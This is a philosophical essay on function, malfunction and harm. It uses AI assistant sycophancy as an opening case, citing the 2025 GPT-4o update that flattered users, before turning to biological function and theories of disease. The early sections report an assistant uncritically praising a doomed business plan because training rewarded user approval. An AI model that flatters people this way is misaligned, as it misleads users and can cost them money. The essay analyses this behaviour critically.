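# Malfunction and Harm in AI Systems That Work as Designed

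## What do malfunction and harm mean, and why do AI assistants make them hard to apply?

A thing malfunctions when it fails to work as it should. A person suffers harm when something leaves them worse off in a way that matters to their interests. The two often occur together, as when a car's brakes fail and the driver breaks a leg, but either can occur alone. Both words are hard to apply in cases involving AI assistants, which are programs such as ChatGPT and Claude that answer questions and carry out tasks through conversation.

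Suppose a user shows an assistant her plan for a café and asks whether it is any good. The plan needs 300 customers a day in a village of 900 people. The assistant calls it thoughtful and promising and adds some ideas for the menu. She presses the thumbs-up button, signs a lease and loses her savings within a year. The software did not crash, and it returned fluent, relevant text in a few seconds. Training had rewarded this kind of answer because people tend to like hearing that their plans are good.

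The café answer may not even have contained a false sentence. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) defines AI sycophancy, or flattery, as a tendency to excessively or uncritically validate or align with what users assert, whether that is a fact, a judgement or a feeling. It distinguishes sycophancy from factual error, since a flattering answer can be accurate. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has used a test for sycophancy that partly checks whether praise is in proportion to the merit of the idea (quoted by the programmer Willison, 2026). The café answer clearly fails that part of the test, but it is much less clear that the assistant is therefore broken.

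### Function, type and specification

The function of a thing is what it is supposed to do, as opposed to everything it happens to do. A kettle's function is to boil water, although it also hums and steams up the window. People also use things for purposes outside their function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* gives the example of dinner plates, which hold food but serve equally well as saucers under potted plants. A plate that works poorly as a plant saucer is not malfunctioning, because malfunction is a thing's failure to perform its own function.

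The same entry gives the standard definition of an artefact as an object that someone makes intentionally to accomplish some purpose, which can include software. In *The Metaphysics of Malfunction*, the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker derives the possibility of malfunction from this link to purpose. People make technical artefacts to reach practical goals, and they can fail to reach them, so the idea of a technical artefact already includes the difference between proper performance and malfunction.

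Philosophers disagree about what gives an artefact its function. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Karen Neander holds that the designer's intention settles it immediately. Ruth Millikan relies more on history. In her view, people kept making can openers because earlier ones opened cans, so opening cans is what a can opener is supposed to do. The two views give the same result for can openers but might not for an AI assistant, because the effects its makers intended can differ from the effects that training favoured.

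A token is one particular item, such as the screwdriver in a kitchen drawer, and a type is the design or kind it belongs to. *On malfunctioning software* (Floridi, Fresco and Primiero, 2015) uses this distinction to tell a broken item from a bad design. If one ball-pen writes poorly while others of the same model write well, that pen is faulty. If every pen of the model writes poorly on most kinds of paper, each one performs as well as anyone can expect of its type, and the problem is in the design. Copies of an AI model share the same internal numbers, so there is no working copy to compare with the one the café owner used, and any fault is very likely in the type.

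A specification states what a system should do, and someone can judge the system's behaviour against it. In Floridi and colleagues' scheme, a screwdriver's specification is to turn screws, and its design is a tip that fits the screw and rotates. Mistakes can enter at either stage, or later, in the choice of material. All of them are defects, because a defect is any failure to meet a standard the thing ought to meet. The term is wider than malfunction. For example, a badly designed pen is defective even if no individual pen has broken.

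### How an assistant learns to answer

Developers train an AI assistant to produce answers rather than writing them in advance. They start with a large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, and train it to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of writing. The result, called a base model, can continue almost any document but does not reliably give helpful answers. Developers then train it on examples of good answers written by people or existing models. The last step is reinforcement learning, which OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes for ChatGPT. The model produces responses to a prompt, the company rates them using a set of reward signals, and an update makes higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. Some ratings come from people and some from other models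 trained to predict what people will approve of. OpenAI's signals concern whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written guidelines, and whether users like it. The training objective is the quantity that this process increases, and it depends on the weight given to each signal.

### Three meanings of "works as designed"

Someone who says that the café answer came from a system working as designed could mean that the system behaved as its makers intended, as their written specification requires, or as the training objective favours. The difference hardly matters for a kettle, but it matters for an assistant because the makers' intentions, the specification and the training objective are separate and may not agree.

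To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose training scores each answer from 0 to 10 for accuracy and for how much users like it. The flattering answer about the café gets 2 for accuracy and 9 for liking. A candid answer, which points out how few people live in the village, gets 9 and 4. If accuracy carries 70 per cent of the weight and liking 30 per cent, the candid answer scores higher, by 7.5 to 4.1. If the weights are swapped, the flattering answer scores higher, by 6.9 to 5.5, even if nobody at the company has changed their mind about what a good answer is.

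Something like this seems to have happened at OpenAI in April 2025, when the company released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The training included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. Some expert testers had reported that it felt slightly off, but the small group who tried it before release liked it, and OpenAI released it. The company began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

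The three standards lead to different judgements of that model. So far as an outsider can judge, it did well by its training objective, since the new mix of signals would tend to favour agreeable answers. It did badly by the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, which discourages sycophancy. And OpenAI said that the effects were "not intended".

That last verdict is less definite than it sounds, because it depends on what the makers intended, and their intention was not precise. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI explained that it had designed ChatGPT's default personality to be useful, supportive and respectful, and conceded that such qualities can have unintended side effects. It wanted ChatGPT to be supportive but not too supportive, and its release process included no test for sycophancy that could have shown when support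 became excessive.

Developers write specifications partly to reduce this vagueness. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a clear public target helps people tell whether a behaviour is a bug or a feature. Anthropic's counterpart, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026), describes the company's intentions for its model's values and behaviour. But OpenAI's practice suggests that a specification can differ from what its developer intends. When training teaches a model something inconsistent with the Model Spec, the company treats the conflict as a serious bug, but it may fix the bug by changing either the model or the document. If it changes the document, it has presumably decided that the text was a poor statement of what it wanted. The norm against sycophancy is also one of the document's defaults, which users can override, so the same praise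 might have conformed to the specification if the café owner had explicitly asked only for encouragement.

A model that departs from its specification is not necessarily malfunctioning either. OpenAI usually writes the specification to describe behaviour up to three months ahead, so a model may fall short because its training has not caught up. Training also cannot cover every situation users will bring. A model can also produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in a new situation.

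In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) measured how well six OpenAI models complied with the Model Spec, using 596 short test prompts. Compliance ranged from 72 per cent for GPT-4o to 89 per cent for GPT-5 Thinking. GPT-5 Thinking was also the grader, which is a reason for some caution about its first place. Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because they did not weight the prompts by importance or by how often such cases arise in real use. Still, if every non-compliant answer counts as a malfunction, the best of these models malfunctioned on about one test prompt in nine.

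The document also changes. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI published *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which reorganises the guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports the company's admission that current models do not yet fully reflect the new version. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reproduces a passage that faults a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and also warns against one that privately decides what someone really wants. For the café plan, this seems to call for an answer that sets out the customer numbers and then leaves the decision to her. Such revisions also mean that an answer that met the specification one month could fall short of it the next, even if the model had not changed.

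### Failure, bad design and harm

When a product disappoints, people in everyday conversation mix up three questions: whether it has failed, whether it is badly designed, and whether it has harmed someone. The pen, oven and water heater below, all examples from Floridi and colleagues, show that the answers can combine in many ways.

| Example | Has this item failed? | Is the type badly designed? | Does it harm anyone? |
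| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A stopped clock in an empty house | Yes | No | No |
| A pen whose whole model writes poorly | No | Yes | No |
| An oven, sold without an adequate heat shield, that scorches the floor | No, it cooks well | Yes | Yes, its owner |
| A water heater that leaks carbon monoxide through a failed seal | Yes, in one part | No | Yes, the household |
| A well-made cigarette | No | Not by its maker's aims | Yes, its smoker |

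The oven causes damage even though no part of it is broken, because the manufacturer never fitted an adequate heat shield. Floridi and colleagues call this a misfunction, which is roughly an avoidable bad side effect of normal use. They do not apply the term to every bad side effect. Engineers know that petrol cars pollute, but people do not ordinarily say that a polluting car is malfunctioning, since burning petrol produces pollutants however good the engine is. They add that this judgement could change as clean cars become widely available at a similar cost. Whether a design counts as bad therefore depends partly on what else people could reasonably have built.

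A cigarette can work exactly as its manufacturer intended and still damage the smoker's lungs. Calling it badly designed requires a standard other than the maker's, such as the smoker's interests or public health. AI assistants can raise a similar problem. OpenAI's Model Spec includes an example in which a user wants help with a business plan for a tobacco company. Helping with the plan is labeled compliant, and insisting on an ethical justification first is labeled non-compliant. OpenAI defends this choice on grounds of intellectual freedom. The choice has a lot in its favor, but it means that an assistant can follow its specification exactly and still contribute to harm.

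Whether anything failed in the café case depends on which of the three standards one applies. Whether the assistant is badly designed depends on whether its makers could have built one that was more candid and no less useful. Judging harm also requires a comparison, between what happened and what would have happened if the assistant had answered differently. She lost her savings, so she is certainly worse off than on the day she asked. But the assistant's praise harmed her only if a different answer, such as a plain remark about the size of the village, would have stopped her from signing the lease.

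## When does a part of an organism malfunction?

A cardiologist's claim that a patient's heart is failing seems as factual as a blood pressure reading. A failing heart has a dysfunction, which means that it cannot do what it is supposed to do, or cannot do it as well as one may justifiably expect. The makers' intentions can determine what a can opener is supposed to do, but nobody designed the human heart or specified what it should do, so something else has to determine what it is supposed to do.

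According to *Rethinking Biological Functions*, an article on the Brains Blog, two accounts of biological function have dominated the philosophical literature since the 1980s. Selected-effect accounts identify a part's function with the past effect that explains why organisms have that part. Causal-role accounts identify it with what the part contributes to how the body works now.

### Why hearts exist

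A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound. Both effects are regular, and both can help people survive, since doctors listen to the sound for signs of disease. But only pumping is the heart's function. In his article "Functions" (1973), Larry Wright proposed a test to distinguish a thing's function from its other effects. Doing Z is the function of a thing if the thing is there because it does Z, and Z results from its being there. Hearts are there because they pump blood, not because they thump.

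Wright meant his test to cover both artefacts and organs, but it was too loose. Christopher Boorse imagined a hose that leaks poisonous gas, which knocks out the scientist who was about to mend the hose. The leak is still there because it releases gas, and the gas results from the leak, so the leak passes Wright's test. But nobody would say that releasing gas is the leak's function. Much of the work on functions over the next twenty years refined Wright's idea, as Godfrey-Smith observed in *Functions* (1993). Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander did so for organisms by tying the word "because" in Wright's test to natural selection.

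Some ancestral animals had structures that moved fluid around their bodies better than their rivals' structures did. Those animals left more offspring, which inherited the structures. Over many generations, this made hearts a standard part of vertebrate bodies. Pumping is therefore the heart's selected-effect function, because it is the effect that explains why hearts exist now. The heart's sound accompanied the pumping all along but did not affect which animals reproduced.

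A heart's function depends on what ancestral hearts did, so a patient's heart has the function of pumping even if it cannot pump. If it cannot, it malfunctions. If it pumped silently, it would be unusual, but it would still be doing everything it is supposed to do. Millikan thought that allowing for failure was a large part of what a theory of function should do. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) points out that the processes that produce a device sometimes operate in abnormal conditions, so the device may lack its normal structure and be unable to perform its function.

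Not every failure is a malfunction, however. The function of a sperm cell is to fertilise an egg, and almost none do, but nothing need be wrong with the others, most of which never meet an egg. An adult who has lost the infant's instinct to suckle is not malfunctioning either, since the conditions in which suckling helped are gone. According to Sullivan-Bissett's *Malfunction Defended* (2017), such cases later led Millikan to doubt whether true malfunction happens often, or at all. In her later view, a part usually fails to perform its function because conditions differ from those in which its ancestors succeeded.

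A common objection to the selected-effect account is that William Harvey announced the function of the heart in 1616 and cannot have meant anything about natural selection. Millikan answers that she is offering a theory of what functions are, as chemists did for water, rather than describing what people have in mind when they use the word "function". Neander did mean to analyse a concept, but it was the one present-day biologists use, and Harvey's may have differed. Either answer seems adequate, since Harvey could identify the heart's function without knowing what made it the function.

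### What a part does for the whole

*Functional Analysis* (Cummins, 1975) rejected the assumption that a part's function explains why the part is there. That sort of explanation works for a sundial, because someone put the pointer there believing its shadow would tell the time. But nobody put the heart in the chest for a reason, and its pumping cannot have brought it into existence, because a heart must exist before it can pump.

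Cummins did not think that natural selection fills the gap. In his view, an organism has a part because its inherited genetic plan specifies that part. Selection can eliminate organisms with bad plans, but it cannot alter a plan. His example was the contractile vacuole, a small sac that expels excess water from single-celled organisms in fresh water. Some marine species also have the sac, although they tend to lose water to their surroundings. Cummins argued that the sac is almost certainly present for the same reason in both, so what it does cannot explain why it is there.

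This is less damaging than it looks. Selected-effect theorists claim that the pumping of earlier hearts explains why so many animals have hearts, not that a heart's own pumping produced it. Cummins himself accepted that selection can explain why a certain sort of organism exists. The marine vacuole may have lost an old function. Later versions of the account allow for such cases by tying function to recent selection, so that a part can lose a function that its distant ancestors had.

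Cummins's own proposal is that a part's function helps to explain what the larger system can do. On an assembly line, each worker has many abilities, such as whistling or lifting boxes. A worker's function on the line is whichever ability explains how the line as a whole can turn out cars. Cummins defines function in the same way for any system. A part *x* has the function of doing *F* in a system *S*, relative to an analysis of how *S* can do *G*, just in case:

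- *x* is capable of doing *F* in *S*; and
- the analysis adequately explains how *S* can do *G*, partly by citing the capacity of *x* to do *F*.

If *x* is the heart and *S* is the circulatory system, then *F* is pumping and *G* is carrying food, oxygen and waste around the body. The definition doesn't refer to history. Cummins says that if flying stopped helping pigeons to survive, perhaps because food was plentiful and predators had gone, one function of their wings would still be to enable them to fly. Selected-effect theorists would have to say that the function eventually disappears.

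The heart's sound is harder for Cummins to exclude. Every part of the circulatory system makes some noise, and together they produce a characteristic hum with a throb in it. The heart's beating explains the throb, so a true analysis can show the heart contributing a sound to a capacity of the larger system. Cummins replies that an analysis is more worth giving the simpler the parts' capacities are than the whole's, the more they differ from it in kind, and the more the parts' organisation explains. An account of how small noises add up to a larger one does badly on all three criteria. He concedes that this is a matter of degree.

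Many critics want a stricter criterion for what counts as a function. Millikan objected that, on accounts of this type, clouds would have the function of watering fields because rain helps crops grow. In *Purpose and Design in Organisms and Artifacts*, Bourgeois (2014) concludes that such accounts let almost any effect in a slightly complex system count as a function.

Malfunction is a more serious difficulty for Cummins's definition, which requires that the part be capable of doing *F*. A heart that cannot pump therefore does not have the function of pumping, so it cannot malfunction by failing to pump. The same problem arises for a weak heart that still pumps. The function of a heart is to pump at a certain rate and pressure, and a weak heart cannot do that, so under the definition it does not have that function either.

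Some defenders of causal-role functions accept this result. Boorse says that opening cans is the intended or typical function of a can opener that cannot open them, but not its function without qualification. Paul Sheldon Davies goes further and holds that people who call a part dysfunctional are projecting their own expectations onto it. These replies are consistent, but they leave out much of what physiologists seem to be doing. Neander (2017), in *Functional analysis and the species design*, argues that explanations of how bodies and brains operate use a notion of normal, proper function that Cummins's original definition does not capture.

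Another possible reply to the objection is that what an organ is capable of depends on the conditions. A doctor can say without contradiction that a failing heart is incapable of pumping properly and that it is capable of doing so with medication, because the conditions differ. With medication, the heart's capacity to pump properly explains the body's capacity to move enough oxygen, just as it does in a healthy person. So the failing heart keeps its causal-role function, and it is dysfunctional because it needs something extra to perform it.

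This reply shows that the definition does not strictly rule out malfunction. But "extra" implies a standard set of conditions in which a heart should work by itself, and Cummins's definition does not supply that standard. It might come from what is statistically typical, as in Boorse's account of health, from a history of selection, or from what people want. "Capable" could also be stretched too far. Almost any lump of muscle could pump blood with enough rebuilding, but that should not make it a dysfunctional heart.

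### Is a heart that cannot pump still a heart?

Selected-effect theorists have long claimed that their account, unlike Cummins's, can explain malfunction. In "Malfunctions" (2000) and *Norms of Nature* (2001), Davies argued that the selected-effect account cannot explain it either.

Davies begins from the selected-effect explanation, which always has the same form. Past examples of a trait did *F*, and organisms could pass the trait on. Doing *F* helped its bearers cope with their environment better than rivals without the trait, so they reproduced more, and the trait spread or persisted. He asks what "trait" refers to in this explanation. At the start it must refer to things that could do *F*, because only they gave their bearers an advantage. If the word keeps its meaning, the trait that persists also consists only of things that can do *F*. A heart that cannot pump is therefore not an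 example of the trait, so the norm that hearts ought to pump does not apply to it.

The peppered moth shows why someone might accept this. Before 1850, pale lichen covered the tree trunks near Manchester, and about 99 per cent of the moths had pale wings, which hid them from birds. Soot then killed the lichen and darkened the bark, and by the end of the century about 99 per cent of the moths were dark. Selection had favoured dark wings, not wing colour in general. If the functional type were simply "wings with some colour or other", the wings of every pale moth in a sooty wood would be failing, because they were supposed to be dark. That seems false, because a pale wing is a rival to the dark wing and is not broken. Davies's view, in effect, is that a heart that cannot pump is likewise a rival to working hearts and is not malfunctioning.

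Sullivan-Bissett first replies that Davies's argument about the word "trait" works, if at all, only against parts that never had the capacity that selection favoured. Suppose a heart pumps for sixty years and then stops after an infection. It began with that capacity, so it was once a member of the functional type. Davies says that it left the type when it lost the capacity, but his argument doesn't establish that. Congenital defects remain a problem, because a good theory of malfunction must cover a baby born with a defective heart.

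To cover them, she proposes two conditions for belonging to a functional kind such as *heart*. First, the part must have one of a range of internal structures, and she suggests identifying the range by how the part developed. Its genes must have operated enough like they did in ancestors with working hearts for the result to count as a "reasonable attempt" at a heart. Second, the part must be causally descended from at least one earlier part that had a structure in the same range, had the capacity to pump, and was selected for pumping.

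Each condition excludes things that the other would allow. A person's lungs descend from ancestors who had hearts, but lungs have the wrong structure. A shapeless lump of tissue that grew where a heart should have been also has the wrong structure, so it is not a heart, not even a malfunctioning one. A perfect replica of a heart that formed by chance in a swamp would have the right structure but no ancestors, so it would have no function and could not malfunction.

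Neither condition requires that the part itself can pump. In Holt-Oram syndrome, a mutation in a single gene, TBX5, often leaves a hole in the wall between the two sides of the heart. The organ still works to some degree, and its development departs from the usual course at only one point. Sullivan-Bissett counts it as a heart that malfunctions.

This answers the charge that selected-effect accounts contradict themselves. The success of hearts that pumped explains why things built like hearts exist, and some of those things do not pump well. The word "trait" refers to different things at the start and end of the explanation, but the change is now explicit and does no harm. Maarten Franssen reached a similar result more briefly. He argued that selection can favour a trait if its bearers did better on average, so the ancestral hearts did not all have to succeed.

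The conditions may still put the boundary in the wrong place. A single gene determines whether a peppered moth is pale or dark, just as a single gene is responsible for Holt-Oram syndrome, and a pale moth can have dark parents. If a defective heart with one altered gene still belongs to the kind *heart*, it is hard to see why a pale wing with one altered gene should not belong to the kind *dark wing*. A defender could reply that pale wings belong to a rival kind because they have their own history of selection, from when lichen covered the trees. That seems right for the moth, but it doesn't help classify a wing colour that first appeared last summer. Sullivan-Bissett admits that her range is vague, and says that what selection acted on will determine it. But selection only preserved the structures that worked. To tell which of the failed structures are bad hearts and which are not hearts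 at all, biologists have to use other criteria, such as where an organ sits and how it grows.

Davies also doubts that a process that preserved a trait in the past could place later instances of it under any obligation to perform, a broader objection that Sullivan-Bissett does not try to answer. A selected-effect theorist can reply that "supposed to" here means only having a certain kind of history. That is enough to explain how biologists can classify a diseased heart with healthy ones and still say what it fails to do, but it does not show that anyone has a reason to care about the failure.

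### Flies or dark specks

Even if history fixes a standard, there may be several ways to describe it. A frog snaps its tongue at any small dark thing that moves across its field of view. In a pond, most such things are flies or other edible insects, but in a laboratory the frog will also snap at a pellet. A frog that swallows a pellet has failed if the function of the mechanism behind the snap is to catch flies, but has succeeded if the function is to catch small dark moving things. In the ponds where frogs evolved, catching one nearly always meant catching the other, so the record of which frogs survived fits both descriptions. Philosophers call this problem functional indeterminacy.

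A distinction from Elliott Sober's *The Nature of Selection* (1984) seems likely to help. Sober described a toy that sorts balls by letting them fall through a series of ever smaller holes. Only the smallest balls reach the bottom, and all of those happen to be green. There is selection *of* green balls, because they reach the bottom, but selection *for* smallness only, because their size, not their colour, got them through the holes. In the same way, there was selection of hearts that thump, but selection for pumping.

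However, this distinction does little to settle the frog's case. A ball's colour doesn't affect whether it gets through a hole, but both descriptions of the frog's target mention something that made a difference. The frog snapped because the fly was small, dark and moving, and it lived longer because the fly was food. These are successive steps in one process, and selection depended on both.

Neander and Millikan choose different steps. Neander's "Misrepresenting and Malfunctioning" (1995) argues that a part's function is the most specific thing the part itself contributes. A heart pumps blood, which delivers oxygen and so keeps the animal alive. If the lungs fail, the tissues go without oxygen, but doctors would not blame the heart. By the same reasoning, the part of the frog's visual system that detects small dark moving things has done its job when it responds to a pellet. Millikan looks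 at what the rest of the frog does with the signal. Snapping helped ancestral frogs only when there was food in front of them, so the signal is supposed to coincide with food. A pellet triggers the signal without food, but she would attribute this to abnormal conditions, not to a fault in the frog.

Both of them can therefore agree that the frog with the pellet is not malfunctioning. They would disagree, however, about a mutant whose eyes respond to flies and not to pellets. Its eyes work very well if their function is to detect food, but seem slightly defective if their function is to detect small dark moving things, even though the mutant eats better than its neighbours in the laboratory. Most people would probably say its eyes are not defective. But Neander's choice was the natural one for the heart, and the history of selection does not by itself explain why the frog's eyes should be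 treated differently.

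## What makes a condition a disease, and can harm occur with nothing broken?

A dead muscle cell in an otherwise healthy heart cannot perform its function, but few people would say that the person has a disease, which suggests that dysfunction is not enough for disease. Disease may not require dysfunction either, since someone with crippling anxiety seems to have a disease even if every part of her brain is doing what natural selection favoured. Philosophers of medicine have debated both possibilities for decades, often through the theories of Christopher Boorse and Jerome Wakefield.

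### Two theories of disease

In *Wakefield's Harm-Based Critique of the Biostatistical Theory*, Boorse (2024) defends his biostatistical theory, which holds that a condition is pathological if some part of the body is less able to perform its function than is statistically normal for the organism's species, sex and age. A part's function is what it typically contributes to survival and reproduction within that reference class. If a seventy-year-old man's kidneys filter blood much less well than is normal for men of his age, he has a disease, whether or not he notices or minds. The theory contains no value judgements, but Boorse is happy for people to add them afterwards, for example to pick out the diseases that are serious or that insurers should cover.

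Wakefield adds a value judgement to the definition itself. Fagerberg (2023), in *Medical Disorder Is Not a Black Box Essentialist Concept*, quotes his original statement of the harmful dysfunction analysis, which has two conditions. A person has a disorder if:

- some internal mechanism is unable to perform its natural function, by which he means its selected-effect function; and
- the resulting condition harms the person, or deprives them of a benefit, by the standards of their culture.

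Both men intend their theories to cover injuries and poisonings as well as what people ordinarily call diseases. They also agree that disease requires dysfunction, which gives doctors a factual reason not to diagnose people merely because they are unhappy or others disapprove of them. Nervousness about a job interview is unpleasant, and the opinions of a member of the American Nazi Party are repugnant, but neither shows that anything inside the person has failed.

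Boorse rejects the selected-effect account of functions, which Wakefield accepts. They also disagree about whether a dysfunction is enough for disease. Boorse thinks it is, so he accepts that a dead cell is a trivial pathology and that nobody is perfectly healthy. Wakefield thinks a pathologist who found the dead cell would call the cell abnormal and the patient well.

### Dysfunctions that do no harm

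Wakefield (2014) argues in *The Biostatistical Theory Versus the Harmful Dysfunction Analysis, Part 1* that dysfunction alone does not make a condition a disease. He looked for harmless dysfunctions that doctors had discussed but declined to call diseases. One is situs inversus totalis, in which the organs of the chest and abdomen are mirrored, with the heart on the right. The pathologist Matthew Baillie described a case in 1788, after his students opened a cadaver, and concluded that the reversal could not have affected the man's health. Biologists now trace the condition to cilia, tiny moving hairs that help to establish left and right in the embryo. Wakefield argues that the man's cilia did not function properly but that this did him no harm, so he had a dysfunction without a disorder.

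Boorse replies that there was no dysfunction. If reversed organs make no difference to survival or reproduction, producing the usual arrangement is typical of cilia but not one of their functions. If the arrangement never made a difference, natural selection cannot have favoured it, so producing it is not a function on Wakefield's account either. If the arrangement once mattered but no longer does, producing it could still be a selected-effect function, but Boorse thinks it implausible to call cilia dysfunctional for failing to do something useless. Wakefield thinks selection favoured the usual arrangement but admits that nobody knows why. His example therefore depends on an evolutionary history that he infers from how common that arrangement is.

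A missing kidney is a simpler example, because it plainly cannot filter blood. Wakefield cites studies in which donors lived as long as comparable people with both kidneys, with no loss of fertility or overall kidney function. He concludes that doctors are right to tell donors that the operation won't give them a disorder. Boorse thinks the operation does give them one. Kidneys have so much spare capacity that overall function can remain normal until disease has destroyed about half of their filtering units, but doctors call it a disease before then.

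Infections without symptoms have caused the longest argument. Mary Mallon, known as Typhoid Mary, was a New York cook who gave typhoid to many people, several of whom died. She apparently never had symptoms, although the bacteria were multiplying in her gall bladder. Wakefield points out that observers called her a healthy carrier, and that the tenth edition of the World Health Organization's disease classification, ICD-10, lists carriers in a chapter separate from the diseases. Boorse answers that the same chapter includes missing limbs, which are hardly compatible with perfect health. He thinks that by "healthy" her doctors meant only that she had never had typhoid fever, and that being a carrier could be a different disease. Her death certificate listed her 24 years as a carrier as a contributory cause. He is less sure that every carrier has a dysfunction, because bacteria that grow on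 a gallstone without damaging any cells may be no more of a problem than the bacteria that normally live in the gut.

In latent tuberculosis, the immune system keeps the bacteria under control and most infected people never become ill. Wakefield has argued that these people do not have the disease. But a typical sign of latent infection is a Ghon lesion, a small area of damaged tissue in the lung, and Boorse says a lesion is pathological by definition. Some textbooks call the condition latent tuberculosis, while others keep "tuberculosis" for the active illness and call the earlier stage an infection. Boorse regards this as a difference in labelling, and he seems to be right, since the textbooks all describe the same lesion.

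His best evidence against Wakefield comes from diseases that develop silently. In type 1 diabetes, the immune system attacks the cells that make insulin, often for many years, and has destroyed more than 90 per cent of them by the time the classic signs appear. In coronary atherosclerosis, deposits build up in the arteries of the heart, and the first symptom is often a fatal heart attack. No doctor would say that the victim was healthy until then. Wakefield could reply that losing spare capacity is already a harm, but a kidney donor has lost spare capacity too, so he would have to give up one of his own examples. Common warts are also a problem for him, because dermatologists list them as a disease but tell patients that most are harmless.

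Silent disease also poses a problem for Boorse. Fatty streaks, the earliest stage of atherosclerosis, are present in the arteries of most people by the age of 20, and he infers that most people, strictly speaking, have the disease. Yet elsewhere in the same article he argues that the usual effects of the Epstein-Barr virus, which infects about 95 per cent of adults, are normal because nothing typical of a species is a disease. If fatty streaks are a disease even though most people have them, the virus's effects cannot be normal just because they are common.

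### Harm from parts that work

The coughing, sneezing, mucus and sometimes fever that come with a cold are defences that natural selection favoured because they help to fight infection. The philosopher Lennart Nordenfelt argued that an infectious disease could therefore be a healthy response to a difficult environment, which would make it a disease without a dysfunction.

Boorse and Wakefield both reply that the defences are working because something else has gone wrong. A virus has entered the patient's cells, used their machinery to copy itself, and damaged or destroyed the cells. So a cold does involve a dysfunction, although the coughing that bothers the patient is not itself one.

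This reply works only if some cell is damaged, and in a mismatch there may be no damaged cell. A mismatch is harm that arises because an intact trait operates in an environment unlike the one in which selection favoured it. *A Domino Theory of Disease* (Fagerberg, 2024) distinguishes two kinds. In a "fuel failure", the environment lacks something that a part needs, as when healthy lungs have no breathable air. In a "signal failure", the part responds correctly to a misleading cue. For example, a newly hatched gosling becomes attached to the first large thing that moves in a suitable way, which is normally its mother. If a fox walks past first, the gosling can become attached to the fox even though its attachment mechanism is working perfectly.

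Boorse readily accepts that a normal feature can be harmful in some environments, such as white skin under the African sun or a human's lack of gills under water. It would be odd to call either a disease. A mismatch between feature and environment is a greater problem for his account when nearly everyone already regards the condition as a disorder.

Severe depression might be a disorder without a dysfunction. According to the social competition hypothesis, some of our ancestors became depressed when they were losing to a stronger rival, which led them to give up and accept a lower rank. Those who fought on were more likely to be hurt or killed. If this explains why people become depressed today, depression is something the mind evolved to do, and it cannot be a disorder on Wakefield's definition. Garson, in *The Developmental Plasticity Challenge to Wakefield's View*, finds that conclusion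 deeply counterintuitive. He doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true, and he mentions an objection that it leaves many of the bodily symptoms of depression unexplained. His argument requires only that some hypothesis of this kind could be true. Wakefield's definition rules out disorders without dysfunction, but Garson thinks research should determine whether they exist.

### Prepared for the wrong world

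Garson's own challenge involves a change within a single lifetime. *Daphnia cucullata* is a water flea about three millimetres long. If it grows up near predators, it detects chemicals they release and develops a tough, helmet-shaped head that makes it difficult to swallow. The helmet takes energy to maintain and slows the flea down, so a flea that grows up in safe water doesn't develop one. The helmet is largely permanent. If someone then removes all the predators from the tank, the flea still spends energy on the helmet and moves more slowly, but gets no protection in return, and it would do badly in competition with fleas that have ordinary heads. Garson calls this a developmental mismatch. The flea developed as it was supposed to, but was unlucky that its environment changed afterwards.

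Garson suggests that some anxiety disorders could have the same structure. People who experience severe stress in the womb or in early childhood are more likely to have these disorders as adults. One hypothesis is that early stress prepares children for a dangerous world by making them more alert to threats. If the world later turns out to be fairly safe, they are left as adults with constant worry, tiredness and poor concentration, even though no part of them has failed. The link with early stress is much better supported than the idea that anxiety is an adaptation to it, which Garson presents as a conjecture.

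Wakefield had already responded to a similar case from the psychologists John Richters and Stephen Hinshaw. They imagined a boy who becomes aggressive in an abusive home, where aggression helps him, and stays aggressive after he moves to a kind one. According to Garson, Wakefield considered two replies.

One answer was that the boy has no dysfunction and therefore no disorder. His condition could still need treatment. On Wakefield's view Mary Mallon had no disorder, yet to protect other people, doctors gave her antiseptics and considered removing her gall bladder. His theory also allows doctors to treat a condition that isn't a disorder for the patient's own sake. The boy's aggression or the adult's anxiety could therefore be harmful and treatable without being a disorder. Wakefield also predicts that people will tend to stop calling a condition a disorder once they accept that it involves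 no dysfunction. He cites fever, which doctors regarded as a disorder until they understood what it was for.

Garson is not convinced by the comparison, because a fever usually benefits the patient and a mismatched trait does not. He adds that researchers who explain certain psychiatric conditions as mismatches still call them disorders. Unless Wakefield can give an independent reason for not calling mismatches disorders, Garson suspects that Wakefield is settling the matter by definition.

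In an experiment, Wakefield and colleagues gave graduate students in mental health short descriptions of badly behaved teenagers. The students tended to see no disorder when the behaviour was a useful response to current abuse or gang activity, and to see one when nothing in the story made it useful. The boy's aggression is no longer useful in his new home, so if anything he resembles the teenagers whom the students judged to be disordered.

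Evidence about how people use the word "disorder" may never settle the issue. Fagerberg points out that Wakefield can explain away apparent counterexamples. If researchers call a mismatch a disorder, he can say they must believe, perhaps vaguely, that something has gone wrong inside the person. This makes his prediction hard to refute and also weakens Garson's appeal to what researchers say.

Wakefield's other reply was that the boy does have a dysfunction. He suggested that because families in the evolutionary past were usually fairly safe, the mechanism's function may be to prepare a child for the wider world by responding to conditions outside the family. Extreme abuse at home would then have set it wrongly. Garson objects that preparing a child for the wider world is a remote benefit of the mechanism. Its immediate job, he argues, is to adjust aggression to the level of threat in early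 life, and it did that job. He relies on Neander's view that a part fails only if it cannot make its most specific contribution.

Garson's objection works if the mechanism responds to threats from any source, as the flea responds to a chemical wherever it comes from. The objection works less well if the mechanism evolved to ignore what happens within the family and failed to do so. Nobody is in a position to say how this hypothetical mechanism evolved.

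### Getting something wrong

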